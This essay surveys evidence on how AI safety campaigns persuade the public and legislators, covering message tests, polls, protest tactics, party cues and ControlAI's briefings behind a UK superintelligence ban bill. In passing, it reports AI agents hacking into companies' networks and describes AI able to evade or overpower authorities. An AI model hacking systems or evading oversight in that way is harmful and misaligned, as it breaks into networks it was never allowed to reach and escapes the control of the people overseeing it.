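Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract the public from discrimination, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms.

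Travis M.'s survey also found that people who worried about one AI harm tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two of the 16 concerns was 0.48. People don't seem to worry less about one danger because they worry more about another.

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence about how readers think, but campaigns also compete for limited front-page space, donations and legislators' time. For example, a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing might have to choose between extinction risk and hiring software.

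### Is fear of extinction rising or falling?

Far more people tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction than the message tests might suggest. In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This finding is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. But it is consistent with their ranking of messages, because a person can fear extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling.

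The figure depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University Poll, US, 2026) | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| What chance is there that very advanced AI causes extinction or leaves humanity largely powerless? (AI Impacts, US) | Average 24%, median 11% |
| Name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years (Rethink Priorities (2024), UK) | 9% named AI |

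The question about survival names the danger and measures only concern. Rethink Priorities instead let people think of their own answers. Climate change was named by 58%, and nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction by 42%. The Britons who did not mention AI might still have said they were concerned if asked about it directly. The answer format also matters. AI Impacts got lower estimates when people chose from buttons, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made a low answer seem normal.

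This helps explain why people who study the subject disagree about the trend. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote in November 2025 that such concern was holding steady at around 60%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of people were concerned but only 38% were "very" concerned, so a change in what counts as concern could produce an apparent fall of that size. Concern may really have fallen, but showing this would require asking the same question with the same answer options in both years.

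The 73% figure comes from a single poll, so it doesn't show a rise either. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives, and the answers barely changed. The surge of attention may have changed people's views of AI's distant dangers but not their judgement of its effect on their own lives.

### Which people are easiest to reach?

An average can hide people who respond strongly to a theme that most others ignore. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, while those aged 35 to 44 were more receptive to mental health than other groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Women and people over 65 liked the messages about children. The test had 1,063 respondents, so the figures for the smaller age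 groups are rough.

Seismic also looked for groups that share an outlook. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 questions. The researchers combined questions that tended to get similar answers, then used a statistical model to sort people into 20 groups. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these:

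- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot but fear for their own white-collar jobs. They protest much more often than average.
- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, are older and better off, and worry more about society than about their own jobs. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

The researchers chose these groups partly because their members were already politically active, so the analysis can't show that a message about AI would make them more active. They tested messages on a separate American sample and reported the results by age, sex and vote rather than by these groups. World Guardians also don't fit the paper's theory well, because they are politically active and worry about AI without feeling personally threatened by it.

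Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* divides the British public into six mindsets and offers wording that it says works for both Reform and Green voters. Such wording could be valuable because some messaging advice suits one side better. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for communicators, recommends concrete examples of harm to marginalized communities. But of the 16 concerns Travis M. studied, only inequality and discrimination worried conservatives less than progressives. The differences were small, which is a reason to test the examples on conservatives before dropping them.

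### From nearby harms to frontier rules

People who act on a harm close to their own lives may not go on to support rules for frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety testing, audits and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that the anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped build support for the law, which now covers many kinds of online harm, including some from AI chatbots. The law did grow beyond the case that inspired it, but extending it to other harmful content and services was a much smaller step than going from children's chatbots to the training of frontier models.

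Data centre campaigns have a similar problem, since residents may object only to the project near them.

### How large are message effects, and how long do they last?

Most political messages change few minds. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 Americans during the 2016 election. On average, an advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. People have firmer views about presidential candidates than about AI laws, so a message about AI could have a larger effect.

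The best evidence on choosing between messages comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues. They analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They had a testing company's complete archive, so they avoided the usual problem of researchers publishing only their successful experiments.

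Hewitt and colleagues found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive advertisements were. Common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which ones would work, and a feature that helped in one election might not help in another. The rule that messages about jobs always beat messages about extinction may be just as unreliable, so it is safer to treat the rankings as themes to test than as settled results.

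Small differences between messages can still justify the cost of testing them. If one message persuades 1% of viewers and another persuades 1.5%, the second gains 5,000 more supporters per million viewers. But the top message in a test usually leads partly by luck, so it will probably do a little worse when a campaign uses it.

Effects also fade. In a large field experiment in Texas in 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues found that television advertisements for Governor Rick Perry strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect mostly disappeared within about a week. Longer arguments may have more lasting effects. Coppock and others found that newspaper opinion articles still had substantial effects on readers' views a month later.

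AI Impacts and Ward measured opinions in the same session in which people read the material, so their results show the effect near its peak. Actions need to be measured separately from opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did this by recording both attitudes and signatures on real petitions. Researchers testing AI safety messages could do the same, then contact participants a month later to see whether those who signed would also write to a legislator.

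## Do messengers and protest tactics change the response?

The same proposal can gain or lose supporters depending on who makes it. Experiments on other issues show that a party leader's endorsement can move voters in either direction. Protesters who block roads usually make themselves less popular, but whether they damage their cause is less certain. In some studies, they helped more moderate groups.

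### Whom people trust about AI

Scientists have an advantage as messengers because many people already trust them. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. In a 17-country survey published in 2023 by the University of Queensland and KPMG, people had more confidence in universities and research institutions than in governments or companies to develop and govern AI.

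People trust company leaders and politicians less. Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026) reports that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans to handle AI, but many were unsure or trusted neither party.

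A trusted messenger can still fail to persuade. The argument from expert opinion did worst of those that AI Impacts tested.

People may distrust company insiders in general but believe them when they warn about their own products. Irreplaceable, a group that organised a walkout across the United States in October, displayed seven quotations about the dangers of AI on its web page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Five came from current or former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

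Such warnings may have helped PauseAI's British branch in September. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, but AI agents that hacked companies were also in the news, so it is unclear how much of the surge was due to the messenger. Warnings from company leaders had not convinced the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

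People who distrust the government may still want it to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries and found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in government or technology firms. People who saw AI as risky, or knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation.

### Party cues

A party cue tells people which party or leader supports a policy, which they can use as a shortcut instead of studying the policy. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested these cues in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They asked Americans about ten policies, including the minimum wage and background checks on gun buyers. Some first read that Donald Trump supported the liberal position, some read that he supported the conservative one, and some got no cue. Both cues were believable because Trump had taken both kinds of position over the years.

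On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they thought Trump held. Those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. Few people know much about AI bills, so a political leader's position could have an especially strong effect on what they think of them.

Other experiments suggest that party cues have limits. John Bullock reported in 2011 that when people read a reasonably full description of a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as their party's position did. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested messages on 24 issues and found in 2023 that arguments persuaded partisans about equally well whether or not their party's leader took the other side. Party cues may therefore affect support for a detailed proposal less than support for a slogan, provided people read the details.

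Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attributes the same AI safety law to different parties. The nearest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which tested responses to a party's misuse of AI rather than to its bills. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others read about deceptive uses by Republicans. In a group of 1,477 participants who rated Republicans far above Democrats, 41% said the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately.

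*Support for AI Development* (2024), based on a daily survey, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper suggests that people may like a powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge of it. One election can't establish this, because Trump and several technology executives were also becoming allies at the time.

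Many Republicans have not yet taken a cue from Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% |
| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 10% | 42% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 80% | 73% |

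Republicans' preference for safety could therefore weaken if Trump campaigned against a particular law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most vulnerable to this because both its lead sponsors are on the left, and voters can easily reject it for that reason without reading it. Senator Blackburn took the opposite risk by putting Trump's name in her bill's title, which may reassure Republicans but may alienate Democrats, 86% of whom disapprove of his handling of AI.

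Bills with a sponsor from each party, such as S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, give neither party an obvious reason to object. An unexpected supporter can also help. In a 2018 study of false claims about climate change, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections worked best when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position. A conservative who supports mandatory tests for AI companies may be more useful to the campaign than another progressive.

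### Unpopular protesters and their demands

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protest tactics. Participants learned about movements that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five of the six they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their ideology or earlier views on the issue.

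The researchers' explanation is that observers considered the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and stopped identifying with them. Protesters face a dilemma because the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

A German experiment measured opinion of the protesters separately from support for their demands and got a different result. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) showed people one of three versions of a news story about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists demonstrated in a park next to the ministry, blocked the street beside it, or blocked the street and faced violence from an angry driver. The place and the cause stayed the same, which isolated the effect of the blockade.

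People judged the blockades more harshly than the protest in the park, but their support for the demands did not change significantly. The driver's violence made no clear difference either. However, Joly and colleagues recruited their 1,700 participants through social media and an email list, and 67% were men. Those who read about the park protest gave it an average of 8 on a scale from 1 to 11, so many were probably already sympathetic. Less sympathetic people might have turned against the demands too.

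The response may also depend on how familiar the cause is. By 2023 most Germans had been hearing about climate policy for years and could dislike a roadblock without reconsidering their views. Someone who first hears of an AI pause when protesters block a road has no such settled opinion, so AI campaigners should take the American results more seriously.

### When radicals help moderates

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It can discredit the rest of the movement by association or make the moderates seem reasonable by comparison.

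In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 people. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The experiments therefore do not support some campaigners' hope that calls for an AI ban will make safety tests look moderate, although people did prefer guardrails when AIPI offered a ban as the alternative.

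Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's M25 motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who heard about the protest, so people who follow climate news may have become more supportive for other reasons. Greater support for a moderate group also doesn't necessarily mean greater support for its policies.

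Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab credits the protests with making home insulation more prominent and so helping moderate groups win policy changes. Insulate Britain itself said its direct action had failed.

AI protesters have mostly stayed within the law, and PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. A hunger strike does not block commuters, so the evidence on roadblocks is of little use for predicting how the public would react to one.

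Violence is far riskier. Joly and colleagues write that experiments have consistently linked it to lower support for activists. Transformer reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, who reportedly belonged to Stop AI. A movement with no formal membership can't stop a stranger from acting in its name, but it can make its position on violence clear beforehand.

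### Telling people or asking them

Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group known for disruptive protests, helped researchers test a milder form of confrontation. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes the trial by Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters, which reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. For a week before one of the group's local talks, users saw a randomly chosen advertisement inviting them to register their interest.

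Some advertisements told people to act, with wording such as "don't stand by idly", and others asked politely. The researchers paired each tone with a picture of a flood, a protest or a diverse group of participants. Telling people to act got a better response than asking, and flood pictures got a better response than the other pictures. Advertisements that told people to act and showed a flood got the best response.

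People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite version. This is another reason not to choose a campaign's wording by asking people what they like. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) suggests that a gentle request makes an emergency seem less believable because the tone doesn't fit the situation.

The researchers measured clicks, and Shreedhar acknowledges that they could not tell who came to the talks. Neither LSE article reports how many more people clicked on the directives, so the difference could be small. The people who responded to Extinction Rebellion's usual tone may also have already agreed with the group.

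Engagement was highest in Birmingham and lowest in Cardiff, even though Cardiff faces a greater flood risk. AI has no obvious equivalent to the flood picture. A photograph of a data centre shows only a building, and a hacked company looks the same as any other. Campaigners would have to test whether, without a picture that people recognise as an emergency, "Don't stand by while AI companies gamble with your life" works better than "Please join us to discuss AI safety".

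### How large are the AI protests?

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. In February 2026, about 300 joined a march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised past the London offices of several AI companies, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

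PauseAI drew a record crowd on November 21, when about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC to Downing Street, as CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported. American crowds have been smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a technology conference in September. The October walkout took place in 50 cities and on college campuses, but KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported only about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office.

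| Protest in 2026 | Attendance | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| London, late February | About 300 at its peak | A pause (PauseAI); binding citizens' assemblies on AI (Pull the Plug) |
| San Francisco, September 17 | About two dozen | Stop the AI race |
| US walkout, October 20 | About two dozen at OpenAI; no national total | Freeze AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules |
| London, November 21 | About 1,000 | A treaty that halts training of the most advanced models |
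| London, December 5 | Hundreds | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI |

The London marches grew from 300 to 1,000 people in nine months, doubling about every five months. If that rate continued, a march would match the million people at the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in a little over four years. Two marches are a poor basis for a forecast, though, especially since the second followed an extraordinary autumn of AI news.

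The November crowd was also small compared with September's sign-ups. If at least 20,000 people joined the campaign in September, at most 5% of them marched, even assuming every marcher was a new recruit. The wider public's view of AI had become more favourable. In early October, Navigator Research found that 46% of Americans viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

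### Alliances between present and future worries

The February march brought together people worried about extinction and people worried about AI's present effects. According to Transformer, the marchers included illustrators angry about the use of their work, a musician who wanted AI licensed for legitimate uses only, and many people concerned about data centres' water use. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they disagreed about much but had all concluded "slow down". Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug and helped found Extinction Rebellion, said campaigners did not have to choose between present and future dangers.

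"Slow down" is vague enough for everyone to share. The groups' formal demands, a citizens' assembly and a pause, are harder to combine because an assembly might not choose a pause. By late autumn the groups were leading separate marches over the same route, two weeks apart. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the appeal for the December march, covers misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres but doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction.

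Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reported that 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a proposed data centre. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, named Extinction Rebellion as a co-organiser. The group's experience and supporters could be valuable, but people who resent its past roadblocks may also resent AI campaigners who have never blocked a road.

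Some people in AI safety fear that allies will take over the message. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that a broad alliance would be "overwhelmed" by passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cited claims about data centres' water use. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US prefers to welcome people with any worry about AI, provided they accept the group's proposed solution. That rule at least keeps the demand for a pause intact when people join because of a stolen illustration or a lost job.

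In the United States, a coalition's membership can also signal that a cause belongs to one party. De Simone told Transformer that AI must avoid becoming as polarised as climate change "at all costs", but Irreplaceable's list of 18 partners includes the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE. The partners can reach many people quickly, but most of those people are on the left, and a conservative may conclude from the list alone that the walkout isn't meant for them.

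### A halt won by protest

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to stop a profitable technology. In the mid-1990s few Europeans paid attention to GM food. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first American GM soya arrived later that year, and scientists unveiled Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. Though unrelated to GM crops, mad cow disease and Dolly together made people warier of scientists' assurances about food and biology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France.

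Environmental groups, farmers and consumer organisations used this opportunity to press supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, and most large British chains had done so by 1999. Some activists also destroyed crops. In July 1999, Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 others cut down a field of GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The campaign succeeded, though such tactics may have either hurt or helped it.

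Several governments banned individual GM crops, and in June 1999 five of them said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. The effect on farming lasted much longer, and in 2018 European farmers grew about 120,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with 75 million in the United States.

AI protesters share some of these advantages. The public is already worried, and the GM campaign won without a disaster caused by GM food or a march of a million people. But shoppers gave up almost nothing when supermarkets removed GM ingredients, because the food tasted the same and cost about as much. More than a billion people use AI, many of them at work, and no group of retailers could remove it from sale.

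EU approval rules also favoured the campaign against GM crops. A few reluctant governments could deny a new crop the votes it normally needed, and the European Commission did not force approvals through. A similar group of governments can't stop the United States or China from training a frontier AI model.

Even a complete European halt on GM crops left American farmers free to plant them. That was enough for Europeans who did not want to eat or grow them, but a halt in one region would not protect its people from a superintelligence built in another. The precedent fits data centres much better, because residents who persuade their council to refuse one keep it out of their town, even if the company builds it elsewhere.

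## What makes legislators receptive to AI safety proposals?

Most AI safety proposals need a majority of legislators to vote for something new. Unlike the public, legislators have parties to answer to, seats to keep and little time to study any one subject. Experiments suggest that clear information about what constituents want and phone calls from constituents can each change legislators' votes. There is less evidence that legislators care how specific a demand is.

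### Emails to American state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy and invite them to a webinar. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or just the think tank's background, and whether it presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue, which made six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about competition with China.

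Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the background email. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a later summary by the same researchers, gives 30% for stories. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

These percentages are relative increases. If 10% of offices had responded to the background email about the sender, 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to a story. The experiment shows that both work better than the background email, but not that stories work better than expert information, because with about 2,400 offices in each group, a gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

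Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, or registered for or attended the webinar. This is a better measure than whether someone opened the email. People decide whether to open an email based on the sender's name and subject line, before seeing any story. Some email programs also load images automatically, which can register as an opening even if nobody reads the email. A click usually means someone wanted to know more, but that person may be an aide, or an opponent looking for weaknesses. None of the emails asked for a vote on a safety law, so the results show how to get attention for AI, not how to win support for a policy.

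Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. An email about AI was probably more novel in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, than it is now.

Stories may also help on other topics. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials of emails about substance use. But the researchers wrote to legislators who had already championed the issue, and few legislators have done that for frontier AI.

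### What constituents want

Legislators often misjudge public opinion. In surveys from 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians from both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated support for conservative positions. One likely reason is that conservative constituents contacted them more often.

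Nobody appears to have published the same study on AI safety. Politicians might underestimate support for AI testing laws, but Broockman and Skovron's result can't establish that, because such laws aren't clearly left-wing or right-wing.

Correcting a legislator's impression of what constituents think can change a vote. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled thousands of people in New Mexico on a budget proposal before the legislature considered it in a special session. They sent a random half of the 70 state House members the results for their districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

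But a later, larger attempt failed. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard showing their constituents' views on several issues. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating opinion afterwards. Butler and Nickerson had sent one figure about one imminent vote, which is harder to ignore than a website. To copy them, an AI campaign would need a poll of the legislator's own district, and almost all AI polls are national. A district poll of 200 people would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is precise enough to show majority support if the result is near 70% but not if it is near 50%.

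Phone calls from constituents can also influence how legislators vote. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose Michigan legislators to receive calls supporting an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would vote for it by about 12 percentage points. Michigan has only 148 legislators, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Few politicians want to seem unconcerned about bullying, so calls might achieve less on an AI bill that a large employer in the district opposes.

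CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take their priorities from constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their state influence them more than other residents do. A Republican senator may therefore pay more attention to twenty calls from active Republicans than to two hundred from people who would never vote Republican.

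The New Mexico poll and the Michigan calls each concerned a particular vote. When the legislature has no AI bill before it, a legislator who gets a call about "AI safety" in general can agree with the caller but has nothing to act on.

### Protests and Belgian councillors

The closest test of specific against vague demands on politicians had nothing to do with AI. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a protest about the shortage of affordable housing in their municipality. Each read one description, with three features varied at random:

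| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 people | 500 people |
| Conduct | Chanting peacefully | Some squatting in an abandoned house and disturbing neighbours |
| Demand | Turn a vacant office space into affordable housing | Resolve the housing crisis |

The politicians then rated how likely they were to listen to the protesters, offer them a meeting and raise the issue within their party. Peaceful conduct raised these ratings by an average of 0.25 points on what the paper describes as a five-point scale. The size of the protest made no significant difference to how likely politicians were to listen or offer a meeting, but they were more likely to discuss a large protest with party colleagues and to want police at it.

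The specific demand did no better than the vague one. If anything, it made politicians slightly less likely to listen, perhaps because they felt they already understood what the protesters wanted.

This is evidence against the idea that a concrete demand is always better, but the test has limits. Converting one office is a much smaller request than ending a housing crisis, so the two demands differed in ambition as well as detail. Local politicians also deal with housing regularly and can easily think of a policy themselves. A legislator who hears "make AI safe" may have no idea what to do next, and might get more from a specific request than a Belgian councillor did. Leuschner also measured what politicians said they would do in a hypothetical case, before the stage of passing a policy.

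The politicians' guesses about who was protesting help explain the result on conduct. On average, they thought 33% of peaceful protesters were their own voters, compared with 25% of disruptive ones. Left-wing politicians guessed that the squatters included about as many of their voters as the peaceful protesters did, and they were equally willing to listen to both. Legislators may therefore be more receptive to an AI march if the crowd looks like their own voters. This is difficult to achieve when most AI marches have been in London and San Francisco.

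### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The British campaign group ControlAI has tried persuading politicians one at a time. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that García Martínez held for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, nearly all attended by the politician in person. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

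ControlAI asked each politician to support its three-paragraph *Campaign Statement*. The first paragraph says "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The third says Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

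lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 politicians, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by May 5, 2026. It judges the campaign to be among the fastest of its kind in recent British history. Its authors acknowledge a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

About half of the politicians ControlAI met who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, so these account for roughly 80 signatures at most, if each meeting was with one politician, and the other signatures must have been gained in other ways. García Martínez writes that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, which the group thinks produced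 5 to 10 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Politicians signed ControlAI's statement even though it contained the word "extinction", which aides and MPs had warned would stop anyone from signing. This is a useful correction to the message tests in which extinction came last. But ControlAI never tried a version without the word in a random half of its meetings, so a milder statement might have attracted more people. The statement is also easier to sign than it first appears, because politicians only have to say that eminent people have called for reducing the risk to be a priority, not that AI might cause extinction.

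The statement is a vague call by the definition used here. It names no rule, regulator or penalty, and it does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. Its supporters can want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formally recognizing superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also investing seriously in Britain's own AI capabilities.

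### From a statement to a bill

ControlAI's supporters soon began raising the subject in Parliament. On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

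Sobel then introduced a bill on September 8 to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would ban systems able to cause serious damage to national security by evading or overpowering the authorities. It would also restrict precursor technologies, create criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill.

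| Request | Level of detail | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement | Binding regulation of some kind | 93 at Westminster by May, about half of them MPs |
| Emergency shutdown amendment | A power for one minister, with conditions | 11 MPs as co-sponsors |
| Letter supporting Sobel's bill | A ban with criminal penalties | More than 70 MPs and peers |

At most about three-quarters of the Westminster politicians who backed the vague statement went on to back a severe and detailed bill. That figure assumes that everyone who signed the letter supporting the bill had also signed the statement. The available figures don't show how many people signed both, and the true share is probably lower. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names five prominent signers of the letter. Four of them (John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Robin Butler and Arlene Foster)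 are on ControlAI's list of supporters, and the fifth, Floella Benjamin, is not.

Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, less than a quarter of the number who signed the statement, though its demand was milder than a ban. MPs may not have been asked in the same way, and co-sponsoring an amendment can annoy party managers more than signing a letter does.

Signing the statement may have made some politicians more willing to support the bill, since they had taken a public position and wanted to be consistent. Other signatories might have supported a ban anyway. Sobel signed the statement, proposed the amendment and then introduced the bill, but one committed MP's actions don't show how signing affected the others. ControlAI could test this by asking a random half of its next contacts to support the bill straight away and the other half to sign the statement first.

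The government refused to support the ban but was considering narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Britain still has no statute on superintelligence. After the letter urged Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency for an international agreement, he proposed his Manchester Compact, which offers principles rather than a ban. Giving ControlAI most of the credit would be a stretch, because AI systems had been breaking into companies' networks all summer and other groups wanted action too. Parliament's human rights committee, for example, called for a comprehensive AI bill in September (*UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, The News International, 2026).

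Two climate campaigns show how much a bill's success depends on the government. From 2005, Friends of the Earth asked MPs to back a specific climate bill, and 412 of them signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government adopted the idea, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Zero Hour, a smaller group, has won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers for its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, but Parliament has not passed it. Both campaigns had a concrete proposal with far more supporters than Sobel's.

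Even a vote for a bill can be weak evidence of support when the bill has no chance of becoming law. Republicans in the US Senate voted in 2015 to repeal much of President Obama's health care law, knowing that he would veto the repeal. In July 2017, when Donald Trump was ready to sign a similar repeal, seven Republicans voted no, six of whom had voted yes in 2015. Some supporters of a superintelligence ban may also change their minds if it ever comes close to passing.

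### Do majorities get what they want?

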